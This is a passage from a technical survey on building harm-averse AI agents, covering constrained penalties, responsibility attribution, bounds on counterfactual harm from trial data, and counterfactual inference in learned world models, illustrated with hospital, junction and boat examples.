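Adjusting λ during training doesn't fully solve this. In the hospital, λ would hover around 2, and the agent would give everyone treatment 3 in about 40% of rounds and treatment 1 in the rest. The long-run average is right, but whenever the designer stops training, the agent is left with a policy that gives everyone treatment 3 or everyone treatment 1. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train a policy that takes λ as an input, and they keep updating λ after deployment. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the limits with probability one. In their simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it did so in all 100 runs. In a hospital, though, this method would make one patient's treatment depend on how much harm the agent had recently done to others, which few patients would find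 acceptable.

Randomising may also be unacceptable. Suppose the hospital insists on one treatment for everybody, and a fourth drug has a survival rate of 0.83 and a harm of 0.02. This drug is the best single treatment within the limit, but no fixed λ gives it the highest score. Treatment 3 scores higher than it when λ is below 2.33, and treatment 1 does when λ is above 1.5.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that neural networks have a similar difficulty. If a problem is convex, which means roughly that a blend of two solutions is at least as good as their average, a fixed penalty with the right weight is sure to have the constrained solution among its best ones. Problems in deep learning are rarely convex. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of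 magnitude, hit that target. When the weight was adjusted during training, 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid did. The adjusted weight reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. They admit that a finer search might have found a good fixed weight, but each attempt takes a full training run. The test did not involve harm, so it supports the training method and not any particular penalty.

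If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps growing until avoiding harm is almost all the agent optimises for. Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating endless growth as a warning sign. This shouldn't happen with counterfactual harm if the agent can take the default action, which has a harm of 0 and so meets any positive limit. That is one attraction of the limit on harm that Vaskov and colleagues tested on a simulated rover. If the limit is exactly 0, the proofs no longer apply, because no policy can get strictly below it.

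Other measures of harm don't guarantee that the limit can be met. Under the causal definition of Beckers and colleagues, treatments 1 and 2 have harms of 0.16 and 0.2, and leaving patients untreated has a higher harm than either, so a hospital with only those options can't meet a limit of 0.1. A programming mistake can also make a limit impossible to meet. If the simulator draws fresh random numbers for the default instead of reusing the agent's, "no treatment" appears to harm 25% of patients compared with itself, and even treatment 3 appears to harm 5%. No option then meets a limit of 2%, and λ increases indefinitely.

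Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. They also point out that lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning, while raising a stated limit is a visible decision. A designer can also use both. A limit of 0.1 alone would leave the agent indifferent between treatments 1 and 2, and adding a penalty with a small fixed λ would break the tie.

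### Planning ahead for responsibility

Parker and colleagues anticipate responsibility with a planner that uses neither probabilities nor utilities. It has information about what every agent can do, but not about what the other agents will do or exactly which state the world starts in. It distinguishes three kinds of responsibility for an outcome.

- **Active responsibility:** the agent's actions guarantee the outcome whatever the others do, and the outcome was not inevitable.
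- **Passive responsibility:** the outcome happens, and the agent could have prevented it by acting differently while everyone else acted as they did.
- **Contributive responsibility:** the agent belongs to a group whose actions guarantee the outcome, and the actions of the group's other members would not have guaranteed it.

Contributive responsibility covers cases in which more people took part than were needed. If three men push a car off a cliff and two would have been enough, no man alone could have guaranteed the fall by pushing or prevented it by stopping. But all three bear contributive responsibility, because each belongs to a pair that guarantees the fall only with him in it.

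An agent anticipates responsibility for an outcome if its plan would make it responsible under at least one combination of possible starting state and actions by the other agents. To check a plan for passive responsibility, the planner runs two copies of the problem. The other agents act the same way in both, while the agent follows its plan in one and can do anything in the other. The plan fails the check if the planner can find a case where the outcome happens only in the copy where the agent follows its plan. Holding the other agents' choices fixed plays the same role here as holding the noise fixed. The check is NP-complete, so it may take very long in large problems.

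Parker and colleagues prove that an agent always has a plan that avoids anticipated active responsibility, if such responsibility requires the agent to know that the outcome is certain. This guarantee is weak because a plan can meet the condition and still lead to disaster in all but one case. Avoiding passive responsibility achieves more. If every agent follows a plan under which it anticipates no passive responsibility for the failure of a shared goal, the group reaches the goal whenever it is reachable.

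Such plans don't always exist. In the junction example, each of the two vehicles can move or wait at each of two steps. If the goal is only to avoid a collision, a vehicle that never moves avoids passive responsibility but is actively responsible for its own failure to cross. If the goal is for both to cross without colliding, every plan fails the check, because for each plan the other vehicle might act in a way that makes a different plan the right one. A planner needs some way to weigh these possibilities, but Parker and colleagues leave probabilities to future work. They outline how to run the checks on existing planning software but report no experiments.

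### Weighing responsibility against reward

Probabilities enter in the work of Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. They give each agent a share of responsibility for a bad outcome and subtract it from the agent's payoff:

utility of agent i = expected payoff of i − λ × (responsibility of i)

In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and will crash if neither brakes. Car 1 fails to stop in 20% of attempts and car 2 in 60%, so the risk of a crash is 0.12 if both brake, 0.2 if only car 1 does and 0.6 if only car 2 does.

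The shares come from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among the members of a group. For each set of agents, the method holds their strategies fixed and finds the lowest crash probability that the remaining agents could bring about. An agent's share is the average amount by which fixing its strategy too raises that probability, taken over every order in which one could add the agents. If neither car brakes:

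- car 1's share is ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- car 2's share is ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Car 1 has the larger share because its brakes are better and it could have done more to prevent the crash. The shares sum to 0.88, the part of the crash risk that the cars could have avoided. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility don't sum in this way.

Each agent's best action now depends on what the others do, so Mu and Najib look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. They treat the probability of each action in each state as an unknown. In equilibrium, an agent randomises only between actions that give it the same utility, which turns the problem into a system of polynomial equations. They prove that solving this system takes memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the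 time may grow much faster. Computing the shares also takes a lot of computation, because the number of sets of agents doubles with each agent added.

In the example, braking is worth 3 to car 1 and 1 to car 2, not braking is worth 2 and 3, and a crash subtracts 3 and 1. Car 1 brakes at any positive λ, because braking gives it a higher reward and also lowers the risk. When car 1 brakes, car 2 gains 1.92 by not braking, and its share of responsibility for the added risk is 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08. Car 2 therefore brakes only if 0.08λ exceeds 1.92, so λ must be above 24. Mu and Najib report a different equilibrium, in which both cars brake only some of the time, but they leave out the certain crash when neither brakes.

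A λ of 24 here can't be compared with the λ of 2 at which a doctor gives up treatment 3, because the shares, like Chockler and Halpern's degrees, leave out how bad the outcome is. So λ has to reflect both the severity of the outcome and the aversion to causing it. The same is true when designers change a learning agent's rewards according to blame.

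## What data can say about an outcome that did not happen

A penalty of λ times the harm requires a figure for the harm. The harm figures for the two treatments, 0 and 0.1, came from a causal model that specified which patients were robust, resistant or allergic. A hospital trial would show only that 50% of untreated patients survive and that 80% survive on either treatment.

### Why a perfect trial leaves the harm open

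Each patient in a trial either receives the treatment or does not, so no patient's record contains both outcomes. Suppose the trial is flawless and so large that we can ignore sampling error. Let the harm rate h be the share of patients who would survive untreated but die if treated. It equals the expected harm when each death lowers utility by one unit.

1. Half of all patients survive untreated. Of these, h die on the treatment, so 0.5 − h survive either way.
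2. On the treatment, 0.8 survive. Of these, 0.5 − h would have survived anyway, so the treatment rescues 0.3 + h.
3. The remaining 0.2 − h die either way.

None of these shares can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.2. Every value in that range describes a possible population, as these three cases illustrate.

| Type of patient | h = 0 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
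| Survives only if treated | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Survives only if untreated | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Dies either way | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The first two columns match treatments 1 and 2 in the causal model, but the trial results are the same in all three columns. A larger trial would measure the survival rates more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow the range for h.

If a share p₀ of patients survives under the default action and p₁ under the agent's action, the same reasoning gives

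max{0, p₀ − p₁} ≤ h ≤ min{p₀, 1 − p₁}

Statisticians call these the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. The gap between them is the smallest of p₀, 1 − p₀, p₁ and 1 − p₁. A trial therefore determines the harm exactly only if everyone survives, or everyone dies, under one of the two actions. Sarvet and Stensrud quote Dawid and Senn, who call this "a most unusual state of affairs".

When outcomes have more than two levels, the bounds are often too wide to be useful. Sawant and Stensrud point out that determining whether a treatment harms more people than it benefits is often impossible without strong, untestable assumptions. Measuring only direct harm, as in the robbery example, doesn't avoid the problem. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) splits the share of people harmed into a share harmed directly and a share harmed through an intermediate variable, and finds that even a randomised trial gives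 only bounds on each share.

An expected penalty is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine its value. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) prove that, when no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome, the expected penalty is identifiable in every environment only if the penalty is a sum of terms that each involve the outcome of a single action.

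Koch and Imai give the example of a judge who can release, supervise or detain a defendant. A penalty for detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released depends only on the outcome of release, so the judge can estimate its average from similar defendants who were released. A penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented depends on two outcomes for the same person, and no data contain both. Counterfactual harm is a penalty of the second type. Koch and Imai also provide an algebraic test that a designer can apply to a proposed penalty before collecting any data.

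Restricting the agent to identifiable penalties limits the preferences it can be given. Koch and Imai show that when there are only two actions, any such penalty ranks policies in the same way as some ordinary loss based on the observed outcome alone. With three or more actions, an identifiable penalty can produce new rankings, but it still can't express an aversion to killing people who would otherwise have lived.

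### Two environments with the same data

Richens and colleagues use this gap between data and harm to prove that, for any objective J(a, x, y) computed from the action, the context and the observed outcome, some change in how outcomes come about makes a policy that maximises J needlessly harmful (Theorem 4). A policy is needlessly harmful if it chooses an action when another has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. They assume that the default action and two others have overlapping utilities, so that the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of the others.

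An agent that must choose one of the two treatments is enough to show how the proof works. In environment A, the familiar one, treatment 1 has a harm of 0 and treatment 2 a harm of 0.1. In environment B, treatment 2 is unchanged, but treatment 1 cures every patient who is not robust and kills 40% of robust patients. Its survival rate is still 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, but its harm is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

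1. In environment A, treatment 2 is needlessly harmful, so J must give treatment 1 the higher score.
2. In environment B, treatment 1 is needlessly harmful, so J must give treatment 2 the higher score.
3. The expected value of J depends only on the action and the survival rates, which are the same in A and B. J therefore ranks the treatments the same way in both, and is wrong in at least one.

To cover every utility function and every J, Richens and colleagues construct an environment in which the default and two other actions have equal expected utility. If one of the other two is more harmful, they mix it with the default, which does no harm, until the mixture is as harmful as the remaining action. They then change how one action's outcomes are paired with the default's, which raises or lowers that action's harm without changing how often each action leads to each outcome.

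The proof applies only when the agent must choose between the two options being compared and cannot take the default action. Otherwise, an objective that gives one point for the default action and nothing for any other is a trivial exception. An agent with this objective would always choose the default, which can never be needlessly harmful because its harm is zero. The agent would therefore count as safe under this definition, although it would be useless in practice.

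The theorem also implies that a harm-averse agent can miss a change in the harm it causes. Suppose an agent maximises utility minus λ times harm, but must learn the harm from outcome data. If environment A changes into environment B, the new data look exactly like the old data, so the agent will still estimate a harm of 0 for treatment 1, however long it retrains. It continues to give that treatment, which now kills 20% of patients who would have lived, whereas treatment 2 would kill 10%.

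An agent that maximises harm-penalised utility is still guaranteed never to do needless harm, but only if its causal model is correct, which Richens and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely in complex domains. So Theorem 4 establishes that avoiding harm requires information that outcome data don't contain, whether or not the agent has a harm penalty.

The penalty does make such information easier to use. If a pharmacologist discovers that treatment 1 kills robust patients, she can correct the causal model and the agent will recompute the harm of every action. But she needs evidence other than the survival rates to discover this.

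### Assuming that an action never makes things worse

One possible source is the assumption of monotonicity, which in medicine means that a treatment never kills anyone who would have survived without it. The harm is then 0, the bottom of the range. Koch and Imai prove that, with two possible outcomes, monotonicity makes every counterfactual loss identifiable.

If a designer assumes monotonicity for every treatment, every harm is zero and the penalty has no effect. The assumption is more useful when there is evidence for it for only some treatments. If laboratory work shows that treatment 1 either clears the disease or has no effect, the designer can set its harm to 0 and leave the harm of treatment 2 anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Treatment 1 scores at least as well as treatment 2 throughout that range, so the designer doesn't need the exact figure. A trial can't confirm monotonicity, but it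 can refute it if some group of patients survives less often with the treatment than without it.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, by Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), is unusually clear about which of its assumptions an experiment can check. In its setting, an expert must pick an image's label from a short list provided by software, and harm means an error she would not have made alone.

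The stronger assumption, counterfactual monotonicity, concerns a single expert looking at a single image. If she would pick the true label from a long list, she would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. The software can then do harm only by leaving the true label off the list, so

harm = share of images where the expert is right alone and the list omits the true label

The designer can calculate this from a record of experts working alone, before anyone uses the software. But no experiment can check the assumption, because it is about what the same person would do with each of two lists in the same circumstances.

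The weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, is that experts on average succeed at least as often with the shorter list. An experiment can check this by giving different lists to different people. The formula above then becomes a lower bound. For the upper bound, consider images whose true label is on the list. Experts who use the list are wrong on these images no more often than experts working alone. Even if every error with the list came from someone who would have been right alone, the harm on these images could be no larger than the error rate of experts working alone. The upper bound is therefore

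lower bound + share of images where the expert is wrong alone and the list contains the true label

The gap between the bounds can be very large. Suppose experts working alone are right on 77% of images. On 1% of all images, they are right but the list omits the true label, and on another 3%, they are wrong and the list omits it. The harm is then 0.01 under the stronger assumption, but can be anything from 0.01 to 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21 under the weaker one. Straitouri and colleagues say that the gap was often large in their experiments too.

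Longer lists do less harm under counterfactual monotonicity, so to keep expected harm below a limit α, their method looks for the shortest setting that satisfies

[n / (n + 1)] × observed harm + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of cases in a calibration set. The second term allows for sampling error. With 99 cases it is already 0.01, so a limit of 1% would permit no observed harm at all.

They tested the method on 32,431 judgements that 145 people made about noisy photographs, and used five image classifiers to produce the lists. In a second dataset, 2,751 people made 194,407 judgements while being shown lists. Every setting that restricted people's choices did some harm. The settings that the method selected usually kept harm within limits of 1% and 5%, although it often rejected others that would also have stayed within those limits. The most accurate settings exceeded the 1% limit.

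The finding that the lists always do some harm is robust, because the measured harm is also the lower bound under the weaker assumption. The evidence that harm stayed within the limits is less robust, because the researchers used counterfactual monotonicity in the main experiments both to choose the settings and to measure the resulting harm. These experiments show that the method works despite sampling error, but they can't show that the assumption is true.

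### Assuming a correlation

A designer can also assume how strongly a person's outcomes under two actions are related. The model of treatment 2 does this when it makes allergy independent of robustness. Let ρ be the correlation between surviving untreated and surviving on the treatment. With survival rates of 0.5 and 0.8,

h = 0.1 − 0.2ρ

and ρ can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. In the original model, ρ is 0.5 for treatment 1 and 0 for treatment 2. A designer who assumes the same correlation for both treatments will always find them equally harmful, whatever value she picks. To distinguish them, she needs a separate value for each treatment, which requires knowing something about how the drugs work.

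Li and colleagues extend this approach to outcomes measured on a scale by using a copula, a function that joins two separate distributions into a joint one. If the outcomes are normally distributed and the copula is Gaussian, the harm rate of action a relative to a′ in state x is

Φ{[r(x, a′) − r(x, a)] / σ}, where σ² = σ_a² + σ_a′² − 2ρσ_aσ_a′

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, r is the mean outcome of an action, and σ_a and σ_a′ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes. Data on people who took each action are enough to estimate every parameter except ρ. If the mean outcome of action a is 1 point higher than that of a′, and both outcomes have a standard deviation of 2, the harm rate is 0.36 when ρ = 0, 0.31 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.13 when ρ = 0.9.

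Li and colleagues state that ρ is not identifiable, and recommend varying it over a plausible range to see whether the conclusions change. This is much better than picking one value, but it doesn't cover every possibility. In the example, moving ρ from 1 to −1 raises the harm rate from 0 to 0.40. However, the same two distributions are consistent with harm rates of up to 0.80, since 80% of people might lose a tiny amount while the other 20% gain about 5 points each. No Gaussian copula produces that pattern, so a conclusion that holds for every value of ρ could still be wrong.

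### Collecting more data

Extra data can narrow the range without assuming a correlation. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, applies the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds separately to each group of people who share the same measured characteristics, and then averages the results. He proves that these are the tightest bounds the data allow:

average of max{0, p₀(x) − p₁(x)} ≤ h ≤ average of min{p₀(x), 1 − p₁(x)}

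where p₀(x) and p₁(x) are the survival rates in the group with characteristics x.

Suppose a blood test flags 30% of patients, including everyone who is allergic to treatment 2. Two thirds of the flagged patients are allergic, so only the other third survive on treatment 2, whereas half would survive untreated. The harm rate among flagged patients is therefore between 1/6 and 1/2. Everyone else survives on treatment 2, so their harm rate is 0. The harm rate across all patients is then between 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.05 and 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15, a range half as wide as the original.

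Even a perfect test for resistance to treatment 1 would leave the range for that treatment at 0 to 0.2. Half of resistant patients survive with the drug and half survive without it, but these rates don't show whether the same patients survive in both cases. A test for robustness would make the harm identifiable, because it predicts with certainty who survives untreated. Kallus proves that, in general, the harm is identifiable only if the outcome of at least one action is certain in nearly every group where the two policies differ.

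In a simulation, Kallus's range for the share harmed shrank from 0–0.5 to a single value of 0.25 as the background characteristics became more informative. He also reanalysed an experiment in which unemployed people in France received standard benefits, publicly run counselling or privately run counselling, and the outcome was whether they found work within six months. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the average employment rate. The lower bound on the share harmed by the switch was 0 without background characteristics and above 0 with them, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people must have been worse off. However, real characteristics are less informative than the simulated ones, and here they narrowed the range only slightly. The analysis also could not identify the individuals harmed.

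Data on what people choose for themselves can have a similar effect. In Mueller and Pearl's example, the trial alone puts the share of each sex killed by the drug between 0 and 0.21. Adding data on people who chose whether to take the drug fixes the share at 0.21 for men and 0 for women. According to Sarvet and Stensrud, such precision is possible only if at least one action has a certain outcome among people who would take the drug, and at least one does among people who would avoid it. Both conditions hold in this example.

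The result is usually less exact. Suppose half of the patients outside the trial choose treatment 2 and 95% of them survive, while 80% of those who don't choose it survive. The trial's overall survival rate on treatment 2 is 80%, so only 65% of the patients who would avoid it would survive on it. The drug would therefore kill at least 80% − 65% = 15% of this group. Since the group is half of all patients, the lower bound for all patients rises to 0.075, but the upper bound stays at 0.2.

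This proves that treatment 2 does some harm, provided that patients inside and outside the trial are alike. Trials rarely record which treatment patients would have chosen. If researchers asked patients before assigning treatments, they could include that choice as another characteristic in Kallus's bounds and would no longer need to assume that the two groups are alike.

### Penalising the worst case

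Richens and colleagues suggest that designers who don't know the causal model penalise the upper bound on harm instead of the harm itself. This bound is identifiable, so a trial provides all the information the agent needs.

For treatments 1 and 2, the upper bound is 0.2, so both score 0.8 − 0.2λ and the agent is indifferent between them at every λ. The upper bound here is the death rate on the treatment, so the agent receives the same penalty for every death after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. This is the same penalty on all bad outcomes that failed to separate the treatments earlier. The agent also becomes more cautious. Withholding treatment scores 0.5, so when λ is above 1.5 the agent treats nobody, even though treatment 1 in fact rescues 30% of patients and harms none.

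According to Richens and colleagues, using the upper bound guarantees that no action breaks the chosen ratio of benefit to harm. This is true when the alternative is the default, because the real harm can't exceed the bound, but not when the agent compares two treatments. Treatment 3, which cures 90% of patients and kills the rest, has an upper bound of 0.1 and scores 0.9 − 0.1λ. At λ = 3 it scores 0.6, no treatment scores 0.5 and treatment 1 scores 0.2, so the agent picks treatment 3. But moving from treatment 1 to treatment 3 brings only three rescues per death, and an agent with a λ of 3 should require four. The agent accepts this trade because the upper bound overstates the harm of treatment 1 more than that of treatment 3.

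Koch and colleagues describe a related method that assigns each policy the lowest value consistent with the data. The method is always available, but they warn that it can be too conservative and may yield no recommendation, particularly when there are many treatments.

Using the lower bound instead would make the penalty pointless. If utility is survival, the action with the highest survival rate does at least as well as the default, so the lower bound on its harm is 0 and it incurs no penalty. No other action can then score higher. The same holds within each group of patients if the agent knows their characteristics. So whenever a harm penalty makes an agent accept a lower survival rate in a problem of this kind, it does so to avoid harm that the data don't prove.

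A designer can still use the bounds to check how much the choice of action depends on unproved assumptions. If one option scores highest for every combination of harms that the evidence allows, the agent can choose it without knowing the exact harms, as with treatment 1 once its mechanism is known. If the best option changes within the range, the designer should report which assumption decides it, or run the test that would narrow the range. For an agent that takes many actions in a row, the uncertainty covers whole sequences of events that never happened.

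## Estimating counterfactuals with a learned model over many steps

A world model learned from experience gives the probability of each next state after each action. Computing a harm penalty also requires knowing where the default action would have led under the same noise as the action taken. As in a trial, the agent's data never contain both outcomes.

### The same probabilities with opposite counterfactuals

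Suppose a patient is either stable or critical each morning. The agent gives a new dose of a drug, and the default is the usual dose. With either dose, the patient has a 0.5 chance of being stable the next morning. Let the noise ε be a random number between 0 and 1. The table describes two structural causal models, A and B, which are identical for the new dose.

| Noise | New dose | Usual dose in model A | Usual dose in model B |
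|---|---|---|---|
| ε below 0.5 | Stable | Stable | Critical |
| ε of 0.5 or more | Critical | Critical | Stable |

Both models have the same transition probabilities. But if a patient becomes critical on the new dose, then in model A she would have become critical anyway, while in model B she would otherwise have been stable. If a stable day is worth 1 and a critical day 0, the expected harm of the new dose is 0 per day in model A and 0.5 in model B. Over ten days, the expected penalty is 0 in model A and 5λ in model B.

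*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives a similar example with continuous outcomes and proves that neither more data nor a larger model resolves the ambiguity. Generative models, which produce an outcome from random noise, have the same problem. A designer can get a counterfactual answer from such a model by inferring the noise behind an observed outcome and feeding it back in with a different action. But relabelling the noise separately for each action changes that answer without changing any prediction. Model B, for example, is model A with the noise for the usual dose relabelled.

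### The Gumbel-max model

A designer who wants a single answer has to assume a structure for the noise. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed one that works with any world model whose states are discrete.

1. For each possible next state i, draw a number uᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ). This is a draw from the Gumbel distribution.
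2. Add gᵢ to log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of state i, and move to the state with the highest total. This selects each state with exactly the right probability.
3. Once the next state is known, draw many sets of g and keep only those that would have produced it. This is the abduction step.
4. For each set kept, replace the probabilities with those of the alternative action and find the new highest total. The share of sets in which a state comes out highest is its counterfactual probability.

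Oberst and Sontag use an example with four states to show how much the structure matters. The agent's action leads to states 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the alternative leads to them with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The agent acts and reaches state 2. One way to generate these outcomes is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into a segment for each state, with lengths equal to the probabilities, and draw a random number to pick the state. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have fallen between 0.25 and 0.5, which would lead to state 3 under the alternative, whereas the order 1, 2, 4, 3 would lead to state 4. The Gumbel-max model gives state 2 a probability of 0.77 and state 4 a probability of 0.23 under the alternative.

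State 3 is a strange answer, because the alternative makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before. To exclude such answers, Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability. If state i happened, the alternative could have led to a different state j only if

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ

where p′ is a probability under the alternative action. The ratio is 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4, so only state 4 could have replaced state 2. The Gumbel-max model always satisfies this condition. Oberst and Sontag knew of no other model that does so and can also represent every discrete distribution, but they did not prove that none exists. They also say plainly that data cannot test the assumption.

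Stability can cause a model to miss the harm that a penalty is meant to catch. When there are only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity. Going from treatment 2 to no treatment multiplies the chance of death by 2.5 and the chance of survival by 0.625. The Gumbel-max model therefore implies that everyone who died on treatment 2 would also have died untreated. This in effect assumes that no robust patient is allergic, so the model estimates the harm as 0 instead of 0.1.

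The estimated harm also depends on how the designer divides up the states. If death from allergy and death from the disease are separate states, the Gumbel-max model gives a harm of 0.056 for treatment 2, even though the patients are the same.

### Bounds over every compatible model

Instead of choosing one structure, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, compute the range of answers across all of them. They represent each value of the noise as a lookup table that gives the next state for every combination of state and action. A structural model is then a set of probabilities for these tables. Searching over the tables directly is hopeless, since a problem with 10 states and 4 actions has 10⁴⁰ of them, but Lally and colleagues prove that the search reduces to short formulas. Suppose the observed transition had probability q and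 the transition of interest has probability r. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of that transition is between

max{0, (r + q − 1) / q} and min{1, r / q}

For the two doses, q and r are both 0.5, so the range is 0 to 1 and the observation gives no information. If both are 0.9, the range is 0.89 to 1. The noise structure matters less when the environment is less random.

The ranges widen over several steps because the uncertainties multiply. Suppose the agent made ten moves, each with a 0.9 chance of success, and all ten succeeded. The default policy would also have needed ten successes, each with a 0.9 chance. Its probability of succeeding at all ten under the same noise is between 0.89¹⁰, or about 0.31, and 1.

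Lally and colleagues narrow the ranges with two assumptions, stability and what they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under counterfactual monotonicity, observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the imagined world, and an outcome that could have happened but did not cannot become more likely there. In their three-state example, the agent reaches the middle state when the probabilities of reaching the first, middle and last states were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From another state, they would have been 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Without assumptions, the counterfactual probabilities of the first and last states can each be anything from 0 to 1. With both assumptions, they are exactly 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 and 0.65, which violates counterfactual monotonicity because it raises the last state's probability above 0.6.

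These assumptions can cause harm to be underestimated. For treatment 2, counterfactual monotonicity alone lowers the upper bound on harm from 0.2 to 0.1, and stability lowers it to 0. The formulas also work without the assumptions, so a designer who suspects hidden allergies should at least leave out stability.

Leaving them out reduces precision only slightly in the five test problems: two versions of a grid world, a frozen lake to cross, a simulation of sepsis treatment and an aircraft control task. The parameter p sets how predictable the grid world is. The last two columns give the total reward a policy would have earned under the least favourable compatible model, averaged over 100 observed paths. The robust policy maximises this worst-case reward, while the other policy is optimal if the Gumbel-max model is true.

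| Problem | Mean width of range, no assumptions | Mean width, both assumptions | Worst case, robust policy | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, p = 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.082 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid world, p = 0.4 | 0.646 | 0.552 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.138 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 0.359 | 0.307 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.180 | −99 | −221 |

The robust policy was bound to win this comparison because it optimises the worst case, but the size of the gap shows how much an agent can lose by relying on the Gumbel-max model if that model is wrong. On average across compatible models, the Gumbel-max policy sometimes did better, for example after a sepsis case that had ended in catastrophe. The formulas were also 4 to 251 times faster than sampling Gumbel noise.

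None of these experiments measured harm. To bound a harm penalty, a designer would need the largest expected value of max{0, G_ā − G} across the compatible models, where G is the reward the agent earned and G_ā is the reward the default policy would have earned. The designer could compute this from the same transition ranges, but would have to track the running reward total as well as the state.

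### Allowing for estimated probabilities

The formulas assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly. The same researchers dropped that assumption in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026). They start from a confidence interval for each transition probability and compute ranges for the counterfactual probabilities that hold for every set of transition probabilities inside the intervals and every compatible noise structure. If the intervals contain all the true transition probabilities with 90% confidence, the ranges contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least 90% confidence.

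They tested the method on the more predictable grid world by estimating the reward a good policy would have received on paths recorded under a worse one. The good policy's true average reward is 333.

| Paths used to learn the model | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Probabilities known exactly | 249 | 387 | 138 |

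More data cannot reduce the gap below 138. The remaining 138 comes from not knowing the noise structure. Once there are 100,000 paths, it is much larger than the part due to estimation, even in this fairly predictable problem.

With 100,000 paths, robust policies built from estimated probabilities did almost as well in the worst case as those built from exact ones. In the frozen lake, for example, the policy built from estimated probabilities scored 34.6 and the one built from exact probabilities scored 34.7, while the Gumbel-max policy scored −4.8. Lally and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of changed actions that would have guaranteed a better result. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated this number. A penalty based on that model could therefore attribute a loss to one action even though changing that action alone might not have prevented it.

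In these experiments, the researchers knew in advance which transitions were possible. The method also works if the designer infers them from data, which requires assuming a minimum probability for any possible transition. The method doesn't yet account for hidden factors that influenced both the recorded actions and their outcomes.

### Neural world models

Cameras and other sensors produce too many possible states for lookup tables, so researchers use neural networks to predict what comes next. Some of them use the word "counterfactual" loosely. In *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026), the model imagines several action sequences from the same history but draws new random values for each, so the runs estimate interventional outcomes rather than counterfactual ones. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that two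 imagined runs that both look plausible still fail as a counterfactual comparison if hidden background factors differ between them. A designer can catch this mistake by comparing the default with itself, since any estimated harm above zero must then come from the separate random draws.

*Counterfactual World Models* keeps the noise fixed with a simple correction:

estimated outcome of the alternative = observed outcome + predicted outcome of the alternative − predicted outcome of the action taken

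Suppose a model predicts that a boat will move 10 metres north if it steers north and 10 metres east if it steers east. The boat steers north and moves 10 metres north and 3 metres east because of an unobserved current. The correction adds these 3 metres to the prediction for steering east, giving a counterfactual estimate of 13 metres east.

This correction is exact if the effects of the action and the disturbance add up. If they act as separate forces, the error shrinks quickly as the time step gets shorter. The correction can fail in collisions, or when the disturbance changes the strength of the action, as with a worn motor that delivers only part of the commanded thrust. Data on single actions cannot show which case applies.

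The researchers tested the correction on images from simulators, where they could compute the true counterfactual. In four simulators, it raised the share of variance explained from 38–46% to 86–96% without retraining the model. In a fifth, an underwater vehicle, it reached 90–94% but needed sixteen times as much data. When they used it to find, in hindsight, an action that would have reached a goal, it succeeded in 35–69% of cases, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but did not use the observed outcome. This is strong evidence that observed outcomes carry useful information about the noise, at least in physical systems of this kind.

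The correction has a drawback for a harm penalty because it makes the difference between two actions the same in every case that starts from the same state. If utility is proportional to the corrected quantity, clipping each loss before averaging gives the same result as clipping the average, so the penalty misses any harm that comparing averages would miss. The correction is more useful when harm begins at a threshold. For example, if a strong current pushes a boat into a rock, the correction can estimate whether the boat would have cleared the rock on the default heading in the same current.

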